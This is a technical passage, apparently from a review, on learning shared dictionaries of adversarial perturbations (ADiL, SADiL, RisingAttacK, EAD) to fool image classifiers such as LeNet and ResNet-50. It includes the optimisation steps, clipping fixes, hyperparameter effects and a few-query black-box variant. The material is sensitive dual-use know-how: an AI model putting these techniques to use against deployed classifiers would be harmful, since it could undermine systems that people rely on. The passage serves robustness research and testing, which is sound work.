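The cross-entropy for the target, $\log(1+e^{z})$, is 1.31 at $v=0$, rises to 2.13 at $v=1$, and falls to 0.13 at $v=3$. The label flips at $v=2$. A convex function cannot rise and then fall, so the problem is not convex even with the atom fixed. A gradient method that starts from zero would not reach the successful weights here, because the loss is flat for negative weights and rises at first for positive ones.

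A solver therefore has no guarantee of solving either half. Frecon and colleagues instead update the dictionary and all the codes together, one gradient step at a time. They look for a good stationary point in limited time and don't expect to find the global minimum.

The variables can also be updated in turn rather than jointly. *Learning a collaborative multiscale dictionary based on robust empirical mode decomposition* (2017) builds on proximal alternating linearised minimisation (PALM), which takes a single step in one block of variables and then a single step in the other. PALM has convergence guarantees without convexity, since it never has to solve for either block completely.

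### One iteration, step by step

Let $F$ be the differentiable part of the objective, which consists of the cross-entropy and the $\lambda_2$ penalty. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels, taken at the perturbed image $x_i + Dv_i$, and let $r_i = g_i + 2\lambda_2 Dv_i$. Each iteration of ADiL has four steps.

1. **Joint gradient.** One backward pass through the network per image gives $g_i$. The gradients for the codes and the dictionary then follow from small matrix products:

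$$\nabla_{v_i}F = D^\top r_i, \qquad \nabla_D F = \sum_{i=1}^N r_i v_i^\top$$

2. **Projection of the atoms.** ADiL subtracts $\gamma\nabla_D F$ from the dictionary, where $\gamma$ is a rough guess at a good step size. It then divides every atom longer than 1 by its own length and leaves the others as they are.

3. **Soft-thresholding of the codes.** ADiL subtracts $\gamma\nabla_{v_i}F$ from each code and shrinks every weight towards zero by $\gamma\lambda_1$.

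4. **Backtracking line search.** ADiL tries the full move from the old atoms and codes to the new ones. If the objective doesn't fall enough, it shortens the move by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and keeps shortening until the fall is sufficient.

For example, with a step size of 0.5 and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the gradient step moves a code of $(0,\ 0)$ with gradient $(-0.9,\ 0.05)$ to $(0.45,\ -0.025)$. Soft-thresholding then moves each weight toward zero by up to $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, which leaves $(0.40,\ 0)$. The second atom stays unused because its gradient of 0.05 is below $\lambda_1$. If the images have two pixels and the gradients of other images have moved an atom to $(1.2,\ 0.9)$, its length is 1.5, so the projection returns $(0.8,\ 0.6)$.

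The line search compares the actual fall in the objective with a prediction. For the code alone, the prediction adds the change in the $\lambda_1$ penalty, the gradient times the move, and the squared length of the move divided by $2\gamma$:

$$0.1 \times 0.40 \;-\; 0.9 \times 0.40 \;+\; \frac{0.40^2}{2\times 0.5} = 0.04 - 0.36 + 0.16 = -0.16$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, ADiL accepts the full move if the objective falls by at least 0.08, half the predicted amount. Otherwise it tries the code $(0.20,\ 0)$, which must lower the objective by at least 0.04. Shortened moves can make codes less sparse. If soft-thresholding takes a weight from 0.2 to 0 but the line search allows only half the move, the weight ends up at 0.1.

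ADiL starts with all codes at zero and draws every entry of the dictionary from a standard normal distribution. A random atom for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries and a length of about 55, far above the limit of 1. The objective is formally infinite there, so the first line search has no finite value to compare with. Scaling the atoms to length 1 before the first iteration fixes this, but it also makes their inner products with the loss gradients about 55 times smaller. If none of these products exceeds $\lambda_1$, every code stays at zero. The dictionary's gradient is then zero too, because each of its terms contains a code, and learning never begins. One remedy is to start from the loss gradients of a few training images, scaled to length 1. Each such atom is useful for at least its own image, as long as that image's gradient was longer than $\lambda_1$ before scaling.

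A similar problem can affect a single atom later on. If its weight is zero for every image, it receives no gradient and keeps its current pattern until its weight becomes nonzero for at least one image.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Frecon and colleagues take their guarantee from a general result that Bonettini, Loris and colleagues (2016), in *On the convergence of a linesearch based proximal-gradient method for nonconvex optimization*, proved for a smooth function plus a convex one. Applied to ADiL, the theorem has two parts:

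- Every limit point of the sequence of dictionaries and codes is a stationary point, meaning that no small permitted change lowers the objective to first order. The objective values converge to the value at that point.
- If the objective also has the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property, the whole sequence converges to a single stationary point.

The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property rules out objectives that are too flat near a stationary point $\bar z$. Writing $L$ for the objective, it requires an increasing concave function $\phi$ with $\phi(0) = 0$ such that

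$$\phi'\big(L(z) - L(\bar z)\big)\cdot \mathrm{dist}\big(0,\ \partial L(z)\big) \ge 1$$

for all nearby $z$ with a slightly higher objective. The distance term is simply the length of the gradient where $L$ is smooth. For $L(z) = z^2$, the choice $\phi(s) = \sqrt{s}$ works, because $\phi'(z^2) = 1/(2|z|)$ and the slope is $2|z|$. Frecon and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume the property for many deep networks, since the functions that make up such networks usually have it. This is probably the safest of their assumptions.

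Bonettini and colleagues assume that the iterates have a limit point. ADiL satisfies this assumption without further conditions if its starting atoms are within their bound. The objective never rises, so the sum of the codes' $L_1$ norms never exceeds the starting objective divided by $\lambda_1$. The codes and atoms are therefore both bounded, and a bounded sequence has a limit point.

The smoothness assumption is a bigger problem. The theorem requires the gradient of $F$ to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving a distance $s$ changes the gradient by at most a fixed constant times $s$. ReLU activations and max-pooling put kinks in a network's scores, and the gradient jumps at a kink however short the move. Frecon and colleagues acknowledge that their test network is not smooth, but apply the method anyway, arguing that an image is unlikely to land exactly on a kink. That is a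 good reason to expect the gradient to exist at each iterate, but a step between iterates can still cross a kink, so the theorem doesn't cover their experiments.

Even a smooth network would not meet the assumption as stated. With one pixel and one atom, the $\lambda_2$ penalty is $\lambda_2 d^2v^2$, whose derivative with respect to $d$ is $2\lambda_2 d v^2$. Moving $d$ by 0.1 changes this derivative by $0.2\lambda_2v^2$, which is unbounded in $v$, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all codes $v$. This gap looks repairable, since the codes stay bounded during the run and PALM's theory requires a Lipschitz gradient only on bounded sets.

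The printed algorithm also lacks a step that Bonettini and colleagues include after the line search, where they compare the shortened move with the full one and keep whichever gives the lower objective. They describe this comparison as crucial for proving that the whole sequence converges. Their earlier method, introduced in *Variable metric inexact line-search based methods for nonsmooth optimization* (Bonettini, Loris and colleagues, 2015), doesn't use the comparison and guarantees only that limit points are stationary. An implementer can restore the step by comparing two objective values per iteration.

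Convergence would not guarantee a successful attack. A point where all codes are zero is stationary if no atom is useful enough to enter, and the attack changes no image there. A tester learns more from the fooling rate on new images than from the convergence theorem.

### The mini-batch version

ADiL needs a backward pass for every training image in every iteration. For larger training sets, Frecon and colleagues propose SADiL, a stochastic version that estimates the gradient from a random batch $B$ of images. It updates the dictionary first and then computes the codes' gradient with the new dictionary:

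$$D^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(D^k - \gamma_k \tilde\nabla_D F(D^k, V^k)\big), \qquad V^{k+1} = \mathrm{Soft}_{\gamma_k\lambda_1}\big(V^k - \gamma_k\tilde\nabla_V F(D^{k+1}, V^k)\big)$$

Here $V$ holds all the codes as columns, and $\tilde\nabla F$ is the sum of the batch's gradients multiplied by $N/|B|$, so that it equals the full gradient on average. Even when the batch contains every image, SADiL differs from ADiL because it alternates its updates instead of making them jointly.

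The formula for $V$ applies soft-thresholding to every code, including those of images outside the batch. With 128 images and batches of 32, an image receives a gradient four times its normal size about once every four iterations, but its weights shrink in every iteration. The two effects balance on average, but the codes fluctuate, and a small weight may reach zero before its image is sampled again. An implementer could instead update only the codes in the batch, using their ordinary gradients.

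In their presentation, Frecon and colleagues describe ADiL as the version "with proofs" and SADiL as the one "that scales". They state a convergence theorem only for ADiL, and SADiL's formulas include no line search. Later work by members of the same group has continued to use methods that scale. In *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024) learn shared directions with two stochastic-gradient algorithms. In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) use a greedy algorithm and pass the weighted sum of directions through a non-linear projection.

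### The LeNet experiment

In their 2021 paper, Frecon and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998. They trained it on CIFAR-10, where it classified 62.8% of the test images correctly. They learned 8 atoms from 128 test images, then computed codes for another 128 to check whether the atoms worked on images not used to learn them. Each atom has 3,072 values, so the dictionary holds 24,576 numbers, and the codes for the first 128 images add 1,024. Separate perturbations for those images would take 393,216 numbers.

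A classifier with this accuracy misclassifies about 48 of every 128 images before any attack. For some of those, the second most probable class must be the correct one, so ADiL's target is the true label and a successful attack corrects the classifier's mistake. That correction still counts as a success in the fooling rate. A tester who wants to measure harm should use only images the classifier gets right.

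On a MacBook Pro with an eight-core processor, learning took about 0.524 seconds per iteration. At that rate, the 1,000 iterations in the published training curve take just under nine minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, 10,000 images would take about 41 seconds per iteration, which explains the interest in mini-batches. With the dictionary fixed, attacking a new image took 1.5 seconds. Frecon and colleagues report no times for other attacks on the same machine, so these figures don't show whether the method is faster or slower than PGD or DeepFool.

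Frecon and colleagues set both penalties to 0.1 for the published dictionary, one of the 16 combinations they tried. The picture of the dictionary shows the positive and negative parts of each atom separately. The atoms contain visible spatial patterns, but each atom was rescaled for display, so the strength of a pattern in the picture does not indicate how much an attack changes the image. They also mention preliminary experiments, without giving results, in which the patterns seemed to depend on both the training data and the network's architecture.

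### Can a person interpret the atoms?

In the abstract of a later paper on ADiL, Frecon and colleagues claim that studying the atoms reveals the most common patterns for attacking the classifier. They were less certain in their June 2021 presentation, whose concluding slide has a question mark after "interpretable". Patracone and colleagues similarly claim that their successor method gives a deeper understanding of networks' flaws.

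The 2021 paper supports the claim with the picture of the eight atoms and two example attacks:

| Target label | Weights of atoms 1 to 8 | $\|v\|_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0, 0.6269, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.7819 | 1.41 |
| Dog | 0, 0.3351, −0.5497, 0.0210, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.91 |

These codes are sparse, with two and three non-zero weights out of eight. Since $\|Dv\|_2 \le \|v\|_1$, the perturbations are also small, with a root-mean-square change per pixel value of at most about 6.5 and 4.2 on the 0–255 scale. The codes also show which patterns went into each attack and in what amounts, information that PGD, for example, doesn't provide.

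In the deer example, the original image shows a frog, and the perturbation adds red and removes green in the bottom right, where the frog sits. Frecon and colleagues regard this as revealing the semantics of the attack. A browner animal may look more like a deer to the network, but the paper doesn't test that explanation. The atoms are shared across images, so the same weights would put the same red patch in the bottom right of any image, whatever was there. Two examples can't show whether codes generally favour atoms that cover the object. A test could measure how much of each perturbation falls on the object across many images, and compare this with the overlap after randomly swapping perturbations between images.

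Atom 2 has a positive weight in both attacks, although one target is a deer and the other a dog. It therefore can't simply be a "deer" or "dog" pattern, and its effect must depend on the image and on the other atoms in the sum. The atom with a weight of 0.0210 in the second code adds a pattern with a length of at most 0.021, and the attack might work equally well without it. Setting one weight at a time to zero and checking the label would show which atoms are necessary for an attack.

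The 2021 paper doesn't report how many images use each atom, which we would need to know to call a pattern "common". It also doesn't compare dictionaries learned from different random starts. If a new start produced quite different atoms with a similar fooling rate, the published patterns would be one workable set among many. This could plausibly happen, since universal perturbations changed considerably when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reshuffled the training images. A comparison of two dictionaries should ignore the order and signs of the atoms, which are arbitrary.

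Visible structure also need not come from anything the network has learned. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* shows that a linear classifier can recover images' labels using only the perturbations made by one-step gradient attacks. The proof covers a two-layer network with random initial weights, before any training. The theorem concerns labels and does not predict what ADiL's atoms would look like, but it shows that perturbations for different images can share structure even in an untrained network.

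An untrained LeNet would therefore be a useful control. If a dictionary learned on it had similar colour patches, those patches would probably reflect the architecture or the images, and a tester should not present them as flaws the network acquired in training. Each dictionary takes about nine minutes to learn, so a tester could try several random starts on both the trained and the untrained network in an afternoon.

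## Computing the perturbation for a new image from gradients

Once the attacker has a dictionary $D$, they only need to find a code $v$ for each new image. Frecon and colleagues keep $D$ fixed and minimise ADiL's objective for that image alone over the $M$ weights in $v$.

### The gradient with respect to the code

Raising the weight $v_m$ by a small amount changes pixel $p$ by $D_{pm}$ times that amount. By the chain rule, the cross-entropy therefore changes at the rate

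$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial v_m} = \sum_p \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_p}\,D_{pm} = d_m^\top \nabla_x H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_v H = D^\top\nabla_x H$$

for all the weights together. The pixel gradient $\nabla_x H$ is the same quantity that FGSM and PGD use, and the attacker computes it in the same way, with a backward pass through the network. Finding a code is therefore a gradient-based attack too.

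Changing the code vector by $-\gamma D^\top\nabla_x H$ changes the image by $-\gamma DD^\top\nabla_x H$. If the atoms are orthonormal, $DD^\top$ projects onto their span, the set of all perturbations the dictionary can produce. The change to the image is then an ordinary gradient step with the gradient's component orthogonal to the span removed.

Learned atoms can overlap, and then $DD^\top$ also distorts the step. For example, if the margin's gradient is $g = (3, 4, 0)$ and the atoms are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the second atom points exactly along $g$, so the most efficient change uses only that atom. But $D^\top g = (3, 5)$, so a gradient step on the code moves the image along $-(6, 4, 0)$, which gives too much weight to the first atom's direction. The step still lowers the margin, but the image has to move 6% further to lower it by the same amount. Overlap also requires a smaller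 step size $\gamma$, because with $M$ copies of one atom, the same $\gamma$ moves the image $M$ times as far as with a single copy.

### The steps of the attack

A complete attack on one image goes as follows:

1. Choose the target label and set every weight to zero.
2. Update the code as ADiL does during learning, but keep the atoms fixed: take a gradient step, soft-threshold the weights, and shorten the move if the objective hasn't fallen enough.
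3. Clip $x + Dv$ so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
4. Check the label of the clipped image, save the code if the attack succeeded, and go back to step 2.

Frecon and colleagues clip only once, after the last iteration, and their algorithm doesn't include a label check. Checking the label at every iteration requires at most one extra forward pass and can make the perturbation much smaller.

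The four-pixel example from the first section shows why. The image's margin is 0.18, and its gradient is $(-2, -1, 1, 2)$. Multiplying the gradient by $D^\top$ gives $(-3, -1)$, so each unit of weight lowers the margin by 3 on the top-bottom atom and by 1 on the left-right atom. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.06$, the first iteration gives the code $(0.038,\ 0)$ and a margin of 0.066. The second gives $(0.071,\ 0)$ and a margin of −0.033, which flips the label.

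Without a label check, the optimiser continues past the decision boundary because the cross-entropy keeps falling as the target class's lead grows. It settles at a weight of 0.291, nearly five times the 0.06 needed to reach the boundary. An attacker can avoid this by saving the smallest successful code, or by replacing the cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which stops decreasing once the target class leads by $\kappa$.

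### What clipping does to the linear model

Adding the weighted sum $Dv$ to an image can push a dark pixel below 0 or a bright one above 1. Clipping removes the excess, so the final perturbation may not be a combination of the atoms.

A second four-pixel image, $x = (0.01,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.52)$, has a margin of −0.20, so the classifier predicts the other class and an attack must raise the margin above zero. The code $(-0.08,\ 0)$ adds $(-0.04,\ -0.04,\ 0.04,\ 0.04)$, which would raise the margin to 0.04, but the first pixel can only fall by 0.01 before it reaches zero. After clipping, the margin is −0.02 and the attack fails. The clipped perturbation $(-0.01,\ -0.04,\ 0.04,\ 0.04)$ is also not a combination of the two atoms, since every combination changes the first and last pixels by equal and opposite amounts.

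One remedy is to shrink the whole code until every pixel is valid. This keeps the perturbation in the span, but a single dark pixel then limits the entire pattern. Here the weight could only reach −0.02, which leaves the margin at −0.14.

It is usually better to clip in every iteration, before computing the loss. The derivative is then zero for any pixel pushed past its limit, so only the pixels that can still move contribute to the gradient. In the example, a weight of −0.09 is enough to reach the boundary, compared with −0.067 if the first pixel were free to move.

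Clipping never enlarges a perturbation of a valid image, because it can only reduce the change to each pixel. Frecon and colleagues compute their reported perturbation sizes from $Dv$ before clipping, so the clipped perturbations are the same size or slightly smaller.

### Pixel attacks and universal perturbations as special cases

If $D$ is the identity matrix, the code is the perturbation itself, and the objective becomes

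$$\min_e\ \lambda_1\|e\|_1 + \lambda_2\|e\|_2^2 + H\big(f(x+e),\,t\big)$$

This is almost exactly an existing pixel attack, the elastic-net attack of Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*. They minimise

$$c\,\ell(x+e,\,t) + \beta\|e\|_1 + \|e\|_2^2$$

where $\ell$ is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. Dividing by $c$ turns this into the identity case with $\lambda_1 = \beta/c$ and $\lambda_2 = 1/c$, apart from the different loss. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives Carlini and Wagner's own $L_2$ attack. With the identity dictionary, a sparse code does mean that few pixel values change.

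Chen and colleagues also use gradient steps followed by soft-thresholding, but they clip every pixel within each step. Clipping is easy when each weight controls one pixel value, but when atoms cover the whole image, each pixel depends on many weights and no such simple formula keeps the image valid. They also tried Carlini and Wagner's $\tanh$ substitution and found that it made the results insensitive to $\beta$. They check the label at every iteration and choose the successful image with the smallest distortion as the final one.

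The printed algorithm shrinks each pixel's change by $\beta$ at every step, whatever the step size, while ADiL shrinks each weight by $\gamma\lambda_1$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. At the printed algorithm's starting step of 0.01, a threshold of $\beta$ therefore acts like a penalty of $100\beta$, so copying $\beta$ into a dictionary attack as $\lambda_1$ would make the penalty 100 times weaker.

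At the other extreme, give the dictionary one atom $d$ and use the same weight $w$ for every image. The perturbation is then $u = wd$ for all of them. Since $\|d\|_2 \le 1$, its length is at most $|w|$, so the fixed weight acts as an $L_2$ budget. The $\lambda_1$ penalty is the same for any $d$, and with $\lambda_2 = 0$ the learning problem reduces to

$$\min_u\ \sum_{i=1}^N H\big(f(x_i+u),\,t_i\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|u\|_2 \le |w|$$

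This is a targeted universal perturbation. For the untargeted version, Frecon and colleagues keep the same problem but use the true labels and maximise the loss instead.

### How much longer the perturbation has to be

Restricting the perturbation to the span of the atoms has a cost, which is simple to calculate if the classifier is approximately linear near the image. Let $m > 0$ be the margin over one rival class and $g$ its gradient, so that

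$$m(x+e) \approx m + g^\top e$$

To reach the boundary, $e$ must satisfy $g^\top e = -m$. Since $|g^\top e| \le \|g\|_2\|e\|_2$, the shortest such perturbation is the DeepFool step, which points along $-g$ and has length $m/\|g\|_2$.

Now suppose that $e$ must lie in the span, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto it. Since $Pe = e$, we have $g^\top e = g^\top Pe = (Pg)^\top e$. Repeating the argument with $Pg$ in place of $g$ gives

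$$\|e\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|Pg\|_2}, \qquad e = -\frac{m}{\|Pg\|_2^2}\,Pg$$

Restricting the perturbation to the span of the atoms therefore lengthens it by a factor of $\|g\|_2/\|Pg\|_2$, which depends only on the angle between the gradient and the span. If $Pg = 0$, no combination of the atoms can reach the boundary under the linear model. For linearly independent atoms that aren't orthonormal, the projection is $P = D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top$.

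With $g = (3, 4, 0)$ and a margin of 1, the formula gives:

| Atoms | $Pg$ | Shortest perturbation | $L_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | (3, 4, 0) | (−0.12, −0.16, 0) | 0.200 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (−0.333, 0, 0) | 0.333 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) | (−0.333, 0, 0) | 0.333 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | (−0.12, −0.16, 0) | 0.200 |

Adding the atom $(0, 0, 1)$ doesn't help, because the margin doesn't depend on the third pixel. The single atom $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ does better than the other two together because it points along the gradient.

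The restriction can also change which rival class is easiest to reach. Suppose a second rival has the same margin of 1 and gradient $(4, 0, 0)$. Without a restriction, its boundary is 0.25 away, further than the first rival's at 0.2. With only the atom $(1, 0, 0)$, the second rival's boundary is still 0.25 away, but the first rival's is 0.333 away. An attacker with enough time should therefore compute $m/\|Pg\|_2$ for several rivals and target the one with the smallest value.

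Randomly chosen atoms provide a baseline. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that for a linear classifier on $n$ pixel values, restricting the perturbation to a random $M$-dimensional subspace makes it about $\sqrt{n/M}$ times as long, because the subspace captures, on average, a share $M/n$ of the gradient's squared length. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 5.5 with 100 random atoms and about 20 with 8. These values are rough because the theorem's bounds are tight only for a few hundred atoms or more.

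Well-chosen atoms lengthen the perturbation much less than a random subspace of the same dimension does. Guo, Frank and Weinberger measured a factor of about 1.6 with 2,352 cosine atoms, whereas a random subspace with that many dimensions would lengthen the perturbation about eightfold.

Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to curved boundaries, but the curvature they allow shrinks in proportion to $M/n$. For 100 random atoms on CIFAR-10, their condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least about 150 times the image's distance from the boundary. A dictionary that fits badly requires a longer perturbation, which takes the image further from the point where the attacker measured the gradient and makes the linear estimate less reliable.

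The formula also explains why the top $M$ right singular vectors of stacked unit-length gradients make good atoms. Among all sets of $M$ orthonormal atoms, they capture the largest average share of the gradients' squared length. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives a theorem to explain why subspaces of this kind contain successful perturbations. It does not address how accurately a finite sample of images estimates the leading direction.

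A tester can apply the formula before running any attack. One backward pass per held-out image gives the margin's gradient $g$, and the ratio $\|Pg\|_2/\|g\|_2$ then measures how well the dictionary fits that image. If the ratio is 0.5, a perturbation built from the dictionary has to be about twice as long as an unrestricted one. Frecon and colleagues don't report this ratio for their learned atoms. It would also help check the later claim by Patracone and colleagues that their model can express any specific perturbation as a combination of universal directions. That claim can't be exactly true of every perturbation when there are fewer directions than pixel values, but a high ratio would show that the dictionary can produce a substitute of similar length.

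### A new dictionary for every image

An attacker can avoid this by building the atoms from the image's own gradients. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) does this with an attack called RisingAttacK, which rebuilds the dictionary at every iteration. The attacker lists $K$ classes and tries to make the network rank them as its top $K$ in that order. With $K = 1$, this is an ordinary targeted attack.

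RisingAttacK first reduces the network's 1,000 logits to $6K+1$ numbers: the logits of the $K$ targets, those of the $5K$ highest-scoring other classes, and a smooth maximum of the rest. It arranges them in the desired order, in which each number should be larger than the next. Let $s_i$ be the $(i+1)$-th number minus the $i$-th, so that every $s_i$ must become negative. The gradients of the $6K$ differences are the rows of what Paniagua and colleagues call the adversarial Jacobian, $A$. To first order, the attack succeeds if

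$$s + Ae \le -\mu$$

in every entry, where $\mu$ is a small safety margin. This is stricter than necessary, because it also keeps the leading non-target classes in their current order.

The atoms are the columns of $V$ with non-zero singular values in the singular value decomposition $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. They are orthonormal and span the row space of $A$. Any part of $e$ orthogonal to this space makes the perturbation longer without changing $Ae$, so the shortest solution has the form $e = V\varepsilon$, where the code $\varepsilon$ has one weight per atom and at most $6K$ weights in total. For $K = 1$, there are at most six weights to find instead of 150,528 pixel changes. A quadratic programming solver finds the shortest code that meets the constraints.

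The span contains every gradient that matters, so $Pg = g$ in the earlier formula and nothing is lost to first order by the restriction. The gradients would span the same space, but singular vectors are more convenient because the code and the perturbation then have the same norm. The result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, since a DeepFool step is already a combination of the logits' gradients at the current image.

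In their derivation, Paniagua and colleagues multiply both sides of the inequality by $U^\top$, which doesn't generally preserve an entry-by-entry inequality. With a single constraint, for example, $U$ is either 1 or −1, and the sign is arbitrary. Choosing −1 reverses the inequality, and the solver may then return a code of zero. Substituting $e = V\varepsilon$ directly into $s + Ae \le -\mu$ avoids the problem without adding unknowns. The attack's high success rates suggest that the error did little harm in practice, or that the released code works differently.

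After solving for the code, RisingAttacK caps the size of the pixel changes at their 99.5th percentile and clips the image to valid values. It then recomputes the Jacobian. In each iteration, the attack searches for the image closest to either the original or the current perturbed image. Staying close to the original keeps the total perturbation small, but staying close to the current image reaches the desired ranking sooner, so the attack switches to the current image after too many iterations without success.

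Paniagua and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that all four of their networks classified correctly, with five random target lists per image. The baseline was QuadAttacK, an earlier method by Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*. QuadAttacK solves a similar problem for the network's last hidden features, then uses backpropagation to find an image that produces those features. The table shows results for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B after 60 iterations, with RisingAttacK first in each pair:

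| Network | $K$ | Success rate | Mean $L_2$ norm | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 99.9% / 100.0% | 0.61 / 1.44 | 0.6 / 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 83.1% / 83.4% | 3.75 / 10.09 | 6.7 / 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 66.4% / 20.8% | 7.03 / 11.81 | 17.0 / 3.4 |
| ViT-B | 1 | 93.9% / 100.0% | 0.44 / 1.57 | 1.3 / 2.6 |
| ViT-B | 5 | 57.1% / 99.8% | 1.17 / 3.64 | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| ViT-B | 30 | 95.3% / 32.7% | 9.73 / 9.67 | 43.4 / 5.2 |

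(The paper's own tables have the $L_1$ and $L_2$ headings the wrong way round, since an $L_2$ norm can't be larger than the $L_1$ norm of the same perturbation.)

The ResNet-50 result for $K = 20$ is the clearest evidence for RisingAttacK, because the success rates are almost equal and its perturbations are well under half as long. The ViT-B results for $K = 5$ are less convincing, because RisingAttacK failed in 43% of those attacks and the norms cover only the successful ones, which were probably easier. Paniagua and colleagues still count this as a win, with a score of 1.76, where a score above 1 means RisingAttacK did better. They calculate the score by multiplying the ratio of the success rates by the average improvement in the three norms, so small perturbations can make up for many failures.

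The running time grows with $K$ because the Jacobian needs a gradient for every number that the attack keeps. Each iteration takes 7 gradients for $K = 1$ and 181 for $K = 30$, compared with one for PGD. None of the atoms carry over to the next image. The paper doesn't measure how much the singular vectors of different images overlap, so we can't tell from its results whether a small shared dictionary would work as well.

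### What a fixed dictionary saves

A shared dictionary spreads the work of finding useful directions over many images. With the LeNet dictionary of Frecon and colleagues, perturbing a new CIFAR-10 image requires choosing 8 weights instead of 3,072 pixel changes.

Each iteration of the coding step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, just like an iteration of PGD, and the line search adds further forward passes. The product with $D^\top$ adds only 24,576 multiplications for the LeNet dictionary, so an iteration takes about as long as one of PGD. The dictionary therefore saves computing time on a new image only if the search needs fewer iterations than PGD.

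Frecon and colleagues don't say how many iterations their 1.5-second attacks took. The learning run took about 4 milliseconds per image and iteration, and at that speed an attack could complete about 370 iterations in 1.5 seconds. The true number is probably lower, since computers process images more efficiently in batches, but these attacks may well have needed more iterations than a typical PGD attack.

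The small number of weights is more useful to an attacker who can read the classifier's probabilities but can't compute derivatives. The attacker can estimate the gradient with respect to the weights by changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect. With 8 atoms, this takes 9 queries per step, compared with 3,073 for doing the same with every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image.

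## Setting the number of atoms, the sparsity and the size of the perturbation

With a smaller dictionary, the attacker has fewer weights to find for each image, but also fewer perturbations to choose from. The other two settings are the penalty coefficients in ADiL's objective, where $\lambda_1$ multiplies the $L_1$ norm of the code and $\lambda_2$ multiplies the squared $L_2$ norm of the perturbation.

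### What the two penalties do

Raising either penalty shrinks the perturbation and weakens the attack, but they act differently. The table gives the exact solutions for the four-pixel image with a margin of 0.18, using the top-bottom and left-right atoms:

| $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Code | $L_2$ norm | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | (0.596, 0) | 0.596 | −1.61 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.291, 0) | 0.291 | −0.69 |
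| 1.5 | 0 | (0.060, 0) | 0.060 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.379, 0.126) | 0.400 | −1.08 |
| 0 | 20 | (0.038, 0.013) | 0.041 | 0.05 |

The $\lambda_1$ penalty keeps the weaker atom out of the code, and when $\lambda_1$ exceeds about 1.63, it stops the attack altogether. With the $\lambda_2$ penalty, the code uses both atoms, in the proportions that lower the margin most for a given $L_2$ norm. At $\lambda_2 = 20$, the perturbation changes the image without changing the predicted label.

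The penalties also put a hard limit on the perturbation. An attack that starts from a code of zero and never raises its objective can't pay more in penalties than the cross-entropy $H_0$ it started with, so

$$\|Dv\|_2 \le \|v\|_1 \le \frac{H_0}{\lambda_1}, \qquad \|Dv\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{H_0}{\lambda_2}}$$

If the target class starts with a probability of 0.2, then $H_0 = 1.61$, and the limits on the $L_2$ norm are:

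| Value of the penalty | Limit from $\lambda_1$ | Limit from $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has an $L_2$ norm of 28, so the smallest penalties allow a perturbation with a larger norm than the image.

### The LeNet sweep

Frecon and colleagues tried the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each penalty in their LeNet experiment, with 8 atoms and 128 new test images. They measured the size of the perturbations as

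$$\text{rMSE} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\|Dv_i\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}$$

rMSE stands for relative mean square error, although the formula averages the ratios of perturbation length to image length without squaring them. An rMSE of 0.1 means that the perturbation is on average a tenth as long as the image. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, this is a typical change of 13 levels on the 0–255 scale.

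They report that raising $\lambda_1$ and lowering $\lambda_2$ increases both the fooling rate and the rMSE, and they consider $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = (0.1,\ 0.001)$ a good compromise. The effect of $\lambda_2$ is expected, since a weaker penalty on size allows larger perturbations. But the effect of $\lambda_1$ is odd, because raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 at $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ lowers the limit on the norm from 40 to 16 in the example above, which should make attacks smaller and weaker.

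If the solver found exact minima, raising $\lambda_1$ would hardly make the perturbations fool the classifier more often. For any low and high value of $\lambda_1$, each solution would be at least as good as the other under its own penalty. Adding these two inequalities shows that the codes' total $L_1$ norm can't be larger at the high value. The rest of the objective, $\lambda_2\|Dv\|_2^2 + H$ summed over the images, can't be smaller there, so the cross-entropy can fall only if the $\lambda_2$ term rises by at least as much. With $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, even an average increase of 50 in the squared norm would allow the average cross-entropy to fall by at most 0.05.

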